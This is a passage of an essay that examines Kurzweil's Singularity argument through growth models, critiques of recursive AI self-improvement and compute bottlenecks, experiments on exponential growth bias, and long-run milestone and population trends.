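| 0.5 | I = (1 + t/4)² | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.90 | 12.3 |
| 1 | I = e^(t/2) | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 | 148 |
| 1.5 | I = 1/(1 − t/4)² | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 | infinite at year 4 |

In the first case, capability is still rising at year 10, but its growth rate has dropped to 14 per cent a year. After one year the three cases differ by less than 15 per cent, and measures of AI ability are not precise enough to tell them apart reliably.

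*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general result. If capability I grows at a rate of at least c·I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of I(0)^(1 − p)/(c(p − 1)), where I(0) is the starting level. This limit is 4 years for the last row of the table, and would be 20 years if p were 1.1. If p is 1 or less and c stays bounded, there is no date at which capability becomes infinite. Kurzweil's Singularity doesn't require such a date, because growth stays finite in his account.

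The value of p also depends on the scale. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. That changes p from 1 to 0 without any change in the machine. Jafari and colleagues claim that p stays the same under any order-preserving rescaling of the test losses behind it. This can't be right, because with a single test such a rescaling could turn I into its own logarithm. The date of a blow-up depends less on the scale, since if I becomes infinite in year 4, so does its logarithm.

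In the threshold model, p rises when machines replace people as the designers. In Kendiukhov's simple version, while people design AI, its growth rate depends on their intelligence, which stays constant, so growth is exponential. Once AI matches them, it becomes the designer, and the equation changes to dA/dt = k·A², where A is the level of AI. If machines start a hundred times below the human level and double every 18 months, they reach parity in about ten years and infinity 2.2 years later.

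Those 2.2 years follow from the assumption that growth is proportional to the designer's intelligence. Kendiukhov shows that if growth depended instead on the logarithm of that intelligence, the result would be a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. He accepts that the past trend can't show which assumption is correct. Human designers produced all of it, and their intelligence hardly varied.

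Real growth would slow down before it reached infinity. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, but say that nobody knows where those frictions would begin in automated AI research. The level at which growth stops matters more than whether it could become infinite. An S-curve that leveled off at either twice or a million times human ability would count against a mathematical singularity, but only the lower ceiling would count against Kurzweil.

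### Software and the complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known attack on steps 3 and 4 in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument step by step. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that this software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought scientists were unlikely to reach that understanding by 2045 unless science accelerated enormously.

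They instead expected a "complexity brake" to slow science down. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A wiring diagram of the brain would not remove the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird. Knowing its complete anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

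In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. He mainly argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the compressed genome is about 50 million bytes, with roughly half of that for the brain, so the brain's trillions of connections must come largely from repeating a much smaller set of patterns. He also denied that software improves slowly. Between 1988 and 2003, he said, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one standard planning problem, with a factor of 1,000 from better processors and 43,000 from better algorithms.

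The genome argument puts an upper limit on the design's length, but a short design can be very hard to find. The argument also leaves out what cells and bodies contribute as the brain develops. The planning problem is a better reply, though it concerns a precisely defined task, where engineers could tell at once whether a new method was faster.

Cannon (2011) argues in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate a system without understanding it. Work on the roundworm *C. elegans* gives reason not to rely on this. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later researchers were still struggling to reproduce the worm's behaviour in a simulation. They could not determine from the wiring alone how strongly each connection acts.

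Cannon was nevertheless right that understanding is not always necessary. Engineers built today's language models by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and they understand only a little of how the models work. The complexity brake slowed research on the brain but did not stop this third route. Kurzweil had favoured a different route, copying the brain, which he called the most compelling scenario.

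### Whether the human level is special

Walsh accepts that machines will become more intelligent than people. In 2016 he expected this within 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might have to painstakingly program much of that intelligence themselves. But he doubts that machine intelligence will then grow at a runaway pace.

One of his objections is that nothing is special about the human level. Intelligence ranges widely, from cockroach to mouse to human, and people differ too, so it isn't clear whether a machine must pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. The natural reply is that the human level matters because humans currently design AI. But this makes the threshold wide, since machines may take over programming long before they can choose a good research question. Kendiukhov accepts that faster growth could begin before AI matches humans in general, if it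 becomes good at AI research first. Genewein and colleagues likewise think a series of large changes may be a better picture than a single step.

Walsh also argues, adapting an idea from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks step 2 is enough. It is weaker once machines reach human-level intelligence, because a mathematician who thought a thousand times faster would produce more mathematics.

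Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to learn tasks. He observed that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without improving their learning algorithm, which people still had to improve by hand. He added that humans are no better at this, and that measured IQ rose only slowly over a century. The comparison with humans is weak because people can't copy and edit their brains as an AI system could copy and edit its program. His observation about neural networks was accurate in 2016, but laboratories now report that their models do a growing share of AI research.

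Walsh's remaining objections concern limits. Some problems get harder so quickly that faster machines barely help. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items. He concedes that approximate methods often do well on such problems, and humans face them too. He adds that intelligence may have a ceiling not far above the human level. He gives no evidence for this, and also says there is no reason to think humans are close to a ceiling.

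### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

Walsh also argues that improvements get smaller, which bears directly on p. He points out that if each generation gains only half as much as the one before, a system may never exceed double its original intelligence. Whether such a limit exists depends on how fast the gains shrink. Gains of a half, a third, a quarter and so on, for example, add up without limit.

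The philosopher David Thorstad developed this criticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have offered little evidence for it. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and physical resources run short. He also points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades without comparable growth in machine intelligence. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

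Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. His comparison between hardware and intelligence is weaker, because it depends on how intelligence is measured. Chess ratings, for example, have risen fairly steadily as computers have become exponentially faster, which looks like diminishing returns. But every 400 rating points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so the same progress looks exponential when measured in odds. The argument that ideas get harder to find doesn't have this weakness, but it leaves the outcome open. Progress could continue if researchers multiplied as fast as ideas got harder to find, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the question as which of these two forces is stronger.

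More and better researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes a year, half spent thinking and half waiting for results. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten it only to six months. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a researcher who always picks the best available hypothesis. Intelligence reduced the number of failed tests but not the time each test took, so the researcher finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and in about 900 when each took a hundred.

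AI research has the advantage that its experiments run on computers, but computers are scarce. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how the companies changed their mix of researchers and computing power as relative prices changed. In one version of their model, the two were substitutes, so adding many automated researchers could speed up progress even without more computers. In the other, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, they were complements, and a lack of computing power would soon limit what the added researchers could do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive.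 They also cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs, so a shortage of computing power would hinder research.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, and eight other economists tried to estimate whether AI progress could already accelerate by itself if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stayed fixed. Their main variable is algorithmic efficiency. If it triples, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power.

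Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with research. For each link the economists use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products to get the feedback exponent p for algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if p exceeds 1. This condition is not defined in terms of human-level intelligence. Partial automation could meet it, and full automation could fail to if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

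For the calculation they rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, which gives a value of 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling either efficiency or training compute adds about seven points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5.
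- **Effect of capability on research.** Nobody has measured this directly, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the real effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. At 15 per cent, the gain would have been about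 ninefold.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One of their own estimates has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent and the feedback exceeds it. But they consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a doubling comes to only about 4 per cent a point, below both thresholds. Engineers' productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because computing power is a large part of the cost.

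An average over 16 points also hides any change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If the feedback did become self-sustaining, it might not stay that way. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, total efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest. The Decoder reported that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed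 up the training of a small language model, but they made only small contributions when starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily.

Money could strengthen the feedback instead, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers and data to make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model but don't calibrate it. They expect it to work more slowly, and it adds five elasticities to estimate, including the effect of AI on the economy, for which they found little direct evidence.

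## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Kurzweil relies mainly on anecdotes for his claim that people expect change to continue at its present pace. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have run experiments on a closely related error called exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to linear than it is.

### Pollution and duckweed

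In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave participants an index of pollution that stood at 3 in 1970 and rose to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. They asked for an intuitive estimate of the index in 1979. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, and at that rate it would reach about 22,000 in 1979. Ninety per cent of the participants gave estimates below half that figure.

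Most answers were probably far below half. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe such answers as continuing the series by a constant growth factor that is much too small. If the true factor is e^b, people use α·e^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the pollution index would grow by 22 per cent a year instead of 172 per cent and reach about 400 in 1979. A straight line through the last two values reaches about 610, so even a linear forecast could have come closer to 22,000.

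A longer series did not help, as the title of the 1978 paper indicates. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, however, participants made much smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, and about a quarter of those who worked with numbers extrapolated correctly. This could matter for technology, because the same progress in computing can be expressed as more calculations per dollar or as fewer dollars per calculation.

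In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers also published three experiments on how people judge the spread of duckweed over a pond. If duckweed doubles its area every day and covers the pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and only about 3 per cent on day 25. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, cite these experiments as evidence that the bias persists even when the growth is easier to relate to than a list of numbers.

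### Savings and loans

Stango and Zinman introduced the bias to economics in 2009. They argued that it makes people underestimate both what their savings will be worth and what their loans cost, and tested this with data from American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. When respondents had to work out the interest rate on a debt from a year of monthly repayments, 98 per cent gave too low a figure. Those with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less and had lower net worth.

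The figure of 98 per cent probably exaggerates how many people neglect compounding. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in twelve monthly instalments of $100, the interest comes to $200, which looks like 20 per cent. The true rate is about 35 per cent a year, mainly because the borrower pays back part of the loan every month and owes only about half of it on average. A person could overlook the falling balance and still understand compound interest.

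Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias more directly. They recruited 569 people from a panel representative of the American population and asked each ten questions about the growth of two assets. In one question, an asset starts at $100 and grows by 10 per cent each period, and the participant has to give the fixed sum that would equal its value after 20 periods. Answers within 10 per cent of the correct value earned 80 cents, and less accurate ones earned less or nothing. Participants worked at home, had a week to finish and could use calculators.

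To score the answers, Levy and Tasoff assumed that people let only part of the interest earn further interest, as if they kept the rest under the mattress. If P is the starting sum, i the interest rate and T the number of periods, a person expects the asset to be worth

V = P·[(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)·i·T]

Here α measures accuracy and is unrelated to the α in the pollution rule. A person with α = 1 compounds correctly and values the $100 asset at $673, while a person with α = 0 expects linear growth and values it at $300. The median participant had an α of 0.53, which implies a value of $375, with $281 from the compounding part and $94 from interest that is set aside and doesn't compound.

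A third of the participants had an α of exactly zero, and only 4 per cent were completely correct. Accuracy did not vary with age or education. Three-quarters gave the right answer for a single period, before any compounding, which counts against the older rule that people use too small a growth factor from the start.

On this model, most people expect growth to accelerate, but by much less than it does. In the long run, the median participant expects an asset growing at 10 per cent per period to grow exponentially at only 5.3 per cent. If the asset starts at $100, the median participant underestimates its value by less than a factor of two after 20 periods. After 50 periods, it is worth about $11,700, while the median participant would expect about $1,560 and someone who assumed linear growth would expect $600.

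Levy and Tasoff also found that complete accuracy was associated with 55 to 90 per cent more assets than complete bias, after controlling for income, education and age. *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings* found that the bias predicted Americans' retirement savings even after controlling for IQ and general financial literacy. These are correlations, and managing savings may also teach people about compound interest. But they make it less likely that the bias is only a product of artificial questions.

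### Five days of coronavirus cases

In the second half of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked people about a real process instead of an invented one. They asked Americans recruited online to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases in the United States on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. They report that participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7 per cent on average, and that conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Participants' estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

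Lammers and colleagues conclude that people see the spread of the virus in largely linear terms, because a straight line described the average guesses far better than a curve did. But the guesses covered only five days, which is too few to show this. By the researchers' figure, cases were doubling about every three days, which means 2.5-fold growth from the first day to the fifth. Over those five days, a straight line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation even in a perfect exponential. The guesses did curve less than the real figures, but their slope was further off.

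People could also make this mistake simply because they don't know the figures. Someone who remembers one figure from the middle of the week and guesses close to it for every day will guess too high at the start and too low at the end, whatever they believe about growth.

### What changes the bias

People's answers depend a great deal on how the question is worded. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, about an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same growth. For slower growth, the figures were 9 per cent a day or a doubling every eight days. About half the students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the rest estimated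 how long the country would take to reach a million. All of them also judged how much the country would gain by moving from fast growth to slow. The researchers asked them not to use calculators.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given the growth rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
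| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days until a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

A doubling time is easier to work with than a growth rate. In thirty days of fast growth, cases double ten times. The median answer of 256,000 implies eight doublings, and the median answer of 15,000 implies only four. Even 15,000 is above the linear estimate of about 8,570, which comes from adding 26 per cent of the original 974 cases every day.

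The students who estimated times did much better, and for fast growth their median answer was exactly right. This is partly because an error in days can't grow as large, since missing two doublings changes the answer by only six days. But a student who expected the disease to grow from 974 cases to 15,000 in 30 days should have expected it to take 76 days to reach a million, and the median student said 30. Apparently people can estimate well when exponential growth will reach a given level even if they have a very poor idea of the level it will reach by a given date.

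Students who estimated cases had the most trouble comparing two growth rates. When growth was described by doubling times, the median estimates were 256,000 cases under fast growth and 15,000 under slow growth, a difference of 241,000. Yet the median estimate of the cases avoided by slowing growth was 82,000. People who make the same mistake about technology would underestimate the difference between a forecast in which computing doubles every year and one in which it doubles every two years.

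Whether a linear or a logarithmic graph helps people more depends on the task. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023), 95 Lithuanian students saw fictional epidemic data for three countries on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When they read a value off the graph, 86 per cent were right with the linear scale and 42 per cent with the logarithmic one. When they judged which of two other countries a growing epidemic would resemble, 60 per cent were right with the linear scale and 96 per cent with the logarithmic one. When they estimated a number of future cases, they guessed too low on the linear graph and too high on the logarithmic one. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also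 made their largest underestimates on linear graphs, especially when the epidemic was already well advanced.

Mathematical training does not reliably improve people's predictions of exponential growth. Half of the Lithuanian students studied computer science and half studied foreign languages. The computer science students were more confident but at first no more accurate. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then showed everyone two slides on how to read the graph, and the computer science students improved more. On the linear graph, where the correct prediction was 640 cases, their average prediction rose from 414 to 615, while the language students' average rose from 282 to 406. Wagenaar and Sagaria had already found that neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes reduced the bias. However, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite another study in which people with more mathematical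 knowledge underestimated less.

Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it either. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked the students who had estimated cases how they thought the others had answered the question about fast growth. Of those given the growth rate, 83 per cent believed most others had answered too low, as did 91 per cent of those given the doubling time, but most of them had answered too low themselves.

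A warning did help in a second study by Lammers and colleagues. Participants who were told that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a steady pace made estimates closer to the real curve, though still imperfect. But the warning also said that cases doubled every three days, which gave them a way to calculate the answer. In a third study, everyone knew the doubling time, and some participants had to estimate the number of cases at four intermediate dates, three days apart, before giving a figure for day 15. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of participants who estimated only day 15.

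The successful methods all make the calculation easier. General advice and pictures have worked less well, and a graph that showed Levy and Tasoff's participants how $100 would grow had no effect on their answers. People also seem to be bad judges of what help they need. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic and found that the amount people would pay was barely related to how much the help improved their answers.

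### From the experiments to the "intuitive linear view"

These results support a weaker claim than Kurzweil's. People usually underestimate the future level of something that grows exponentially, often by a factor of ten or more, and education and money do little to prevent this. If computing power keeps doubling, most people's unaided guesses about the computers of 2045 will probably be far too low.

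But the typical person does not think linearly. Only a third of Levy and Tasoff's participants ignored compounding altogether, and most of the rest allowed for some of it. The biochemists in Kurzweil's story about the human genome also allowed for some of it.

Kurzweil's explanation is also different. He says that people get used to the recent pace of change and feel as though it had always been like that, and that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. Neither explanation fits the pollution experiment. Participants saw the whole history of the index, which had risen about fiftyfold in four years and was clearly not a straight line. If the error came from seeing too little of the past, a longer series should have improved the forecasts, and it did not. People may still judge technology from a short memory, but participants in these experiments made the error even when memory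 played no part.

The two errors can occur separately. An engineer with a spreadsheet can compound any growth rate correctly and still assume that progress will continue at this year's pace. Someone else might firmly believe that technology accelerates but badly underestimate how far it will advance as a result. A spreadsheet corrects only the second error, which is one reason the bias measured in students is weak evidence of how professional forecasters go wrong.

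The study by Lammers and colleagues comes closest to testing the sense of pace that Kurzweil describes, because its participants had to recall how fast something real had changed. They overestimated the figures for the early days, just as a person might remember the phones of ten years ago as better than they were. But the participants may not have known the figures, and five days of an epidemic are a poor proxy for decades of technological change.

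One of Levy and Tasoff's examples shows how a linear expectation could arise without a failure of memory. Suppose a person has $100 in an account that grows by 12 per cent a year and $1,000 in another that grows by 1 per cent. Together the accounts grow by 2 per cent in the first year, and a fully biased person expects the same dollar gain every year. The small account overtakes the large one after about 22 years. After 40 years the accounts hold about $10,800 in total, while the biased person expects $1,980. If computing is the small account and the rest of technology the large one, a person could judge today's overall pace correctly and still greatly underestimate later progress.

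The students' good answers about time are a problem for Kurzweil's argument, because the disputes he describes are usually about dates, like the one with the Nobel laureate over self-replicating nanomachines. The median Swiss student's estimate of when growth would reach a million cases was right or only slightly late. However, the students were told the growth rate, and nobody can look up how fast nanotechnology is approaching a working machine. If experts' predicted dates for such machines are too late, the experts are more likely to be wrong about the rate, or about how much work remains, than about the compounding.

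### Doubting that growth will last

People who expect less growth than an exponential formula predicts may have calculated correctly but doubt that the growth will continue, and they can be right. In March 2020, coronavirus cases in the United States rose to about 200,000. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population in early May. Anyone who expected fewer cases than that was correct, even if their arithmetic was poor.

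The experiments differ in how well they exclude doubts about whether the growth will continue. Levy and Tasoff stated the interest rate and asked what followed from it, so participants had no reason to wonder whether the growth would last. Schonger and Sele did much the same with their imaginary disease. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave only five values of a pollution index and treated the exponential continuation as the correct answer. A participant who thought that a government would act before pollution had risen another 150-fold would have counted as biased. Their result probably reflects some reasonable doubt as well as error, but the later experiments show that people make the error even when they have no reason to doubt that the growth will continue.

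Schonger and Sele accept in a footnote that most exponential processes are limited by a carrying capacity, and that a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. They also object to using "linear thinking" as an insult, because linear approximations predict many processes reasonably well. Kurzweil's critics often expect computing to follow an S-curve. They might be wrong about where growth will level off, but experiments on compound interest cannot show this.

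The experiments described here used pollution, plants, money and disease. Infectious disease alone accounts for about a dozen, by the count that Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, made for a planned review. A direct test of Kurzweil's claim would ask people about a technology with a good record, such as the amount of computing that $1,000 buys, and would put three questions to them:

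1. How much has it improved over the past ten years?
2. How much would it improve over the next ten if it kept doubling at the same rate?
3. How much do you expect it to improve?

Exponential growth bias would make answers to the second question too low. If Kurzweil is right about the linear view, even people who know how to compound will answer the third question by adding the gain of recent years. But people might also give a low answer to the third question because they expect the doublings to slow down, so the researchers would have to ask for reasons as well as numbers.

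## Milestones and world output over the very long run

How much people underestimate change depends on how fast things have actually changed. The longest records are lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, and estimates of world population and output over thousands of years.

### Kurzweil's milestone chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted a few dozen events, from the first living things to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

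A line of this kind means that the wait for the next event is a fixed fraction of the time between the last event and the present. If the fraction is a half, an event 4,000 years ago is followed by events 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago, and so on. Infinitely many events would fit in before the present, so the pattern is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil offers it as evidence of exponential acceleration. His estimate that the pace of change doubles every decade can't apply to the whole chart, because the pace a thousand years ago would then have been 10^30 times slower than today's, and the wait for a single milestone would have exceeded the age of the universe.

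Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted the date on which milestones converge to two lists of milestones, instead of assuming that it is the present. They measured the rate of change as the inverse of the gap between successive milestones. For a year t, the first list gives a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) and the second 1.886/(2027 − t). Under the first formula, the rate doubles each time the years left until 2029 halve. A doubling took about 500 years from the year 1000 and about 15 years from 2000. If the list can be trusted, Kurzweil's doubling time of a decade is therefore a fair description of the early twenty-first century.

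### Better memory for recent events

The main objection to the chart is that people remember recent events better and divide them more finely. For example, the chart lists the telephone and the computer separately but has only one entry for the rise of the mammals, which took millions of years.

A preference for listing recent events could by itself produce Kurzweil's straight line. Suppose that important events have always happened at the same rate, and that an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 4,000 to 2,000 years ago contains twice as many events as the period from 2,000 to 1,000 years ago, but each has half the chance of being listed. Both periods therefore supply the same number of milestones, as does any period that began twice as long ago as it ended. The gaps between listed events then grow in proportion to the events' age, which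 produces the straight line even if history has not accelerated.

Some of the acceleration is surely real, since daily life changed more between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age. But the chart cannot show how much of the slope reflects faster change and how much reflects our better memory of recent events.

Older lists could help to separate the two explanations. If the acceleration is real, lists made in 1900 and 2000 should converge on the same date, whereas if memory produces the line, each should converge on the time when it was made. In 1909, Henry Adams divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but one version of his calculation ended in 1921, twelve years after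 he wrote. This fits the memory explanation, though it is weak evidence because Adams picked his own formula. The dates of 2027 and 2029 could also fit the memory explanation if people remember everything from the past thirty years or so about equally well.

Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen convenient events by pooling fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. The points scatter more, because the dates for early events differ between lists, but they follow the same line.

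This is a good answer to the charge of personal bias, but it does not remove a bias shared by all the authors, who looked back from roughly the same period. Averaging fifteen independent lists would cut their random errors nearly fourfold but leave a shared preference for recent events unchanged. The lists were not fully independent either, since people who write such lists consult the same textbooks. According to Fisher and Severini, much of Kurzweil's data came from the research of a single forecaster, Theodore Modis, who became his most persistent critic.

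Bellina and colleagues suggest that the acceleration happens because new things arise from combinations of old ones. Ten elements can form 1,023 combinations, and twenty can form more than a million. In their model, longer combinations succeed less often, and each milestone on the first list makes the next arrive about 67 per cent faster. This produces the hyperbola, though they point out that the infinity appears only if time is continuous. A version with discrete time steps stays finite at every date.

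They admit that they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones. One is hard to imagine, because the events include the origin of the Milky Way and the emergence of democracy, which can't combine to make anything. American patents, which people can at least count, follow a different pattern. Bellina and colleagues report that the number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, while the number of distinct technology codes assigned to them grew only linearly until 1980.

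### Modis's peak and Huebner's decline

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that in 2002 he found that a logistic curve fitted the growth of complexity better than an exponential and that the rate of growth should have peaked around 1990. In 2006 he added that Kurzweil's case lacked scientific rigour.

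Modis had no direct measure of complexity, so he assumed that all his milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then inversely proportional to that time. His last three milestones fall at about 1900, 1950 and 1995, so the last two gaps are nearly equal, which makes a logistic curve fit considerably better. If he had added a milestone at 1975 for the personal computer, the gaps would still have been shrinking.

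He expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078. Under the fitted hyperbola, however, the wait after a milestone in year t is (2029 − t)/2.054 years, so the milestones after 1995 should come in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis wrote in 2022 that an exponential trend would already have brought five new milestones and that none had appeared.

Nobody has a rule for recognising a milestone. A supporter of the hyperbola could name deep learning, messenger-RNA vaccines and AI agents, and Modis could answer that none of them compares with the Internet. His first date, 2033, is still in the future, but its arrival won't settle the matter unless both sides agree beforehand on what counts.

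Modis's record also shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to Internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis knew that Internet use could not exceed 100 per cent, but the complexity of the universe has no known maximum. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

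The physicist Jonathan Huebner claimed in 2005 that the rate of innovation per person had been declining for more than a century. He took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology, counted them by date and divided by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

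Dividing by population greatly changes the result. A yearly rate of seven innovations per billion people comes to about four innovations in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, so the total rose more than tenfold while the rate per person ended where it began. Huebner's figure gives some indication of how productive people are as inventors, but a person trying to keep up with change has to deal with the total. Critics also objected that historians need time to recognise which recent inventions matter, and that much innovation now happens within existing products, where no chronicle lists it. Kurzweil dismissed the count as based on an arbitrary list of events. That criticism is correct, but it also applies to his own milestone chart, which uses far fewer events.

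### The population hyperbola

World population is a better subject for this kind of analysis, because a person is a definite unit. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates covering about two thousand years. Their formula, in billions, was

N = 179/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

The population formula from von Foerster and his colleagues gives an infinite population in late 2026. They chose Friday 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) made clear that he did not expect the population to become infinite. His serious point was that humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running into limits as fruit flies in a bottle do.

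The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a precise form in 1993. Ideas can be shared without being used up, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology A grows at a rate proportional to population P. For most of history, better technology also fed more people and left the average person about as poor as before, so population followed technology:

(dA/dt)/A = g·P

P = k·A^m

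Here g, k and m are constants. Together the equations give dP/dt = m·g·P², which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated around 10,000 BCE. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. His theory predicts this order, though the Old World also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

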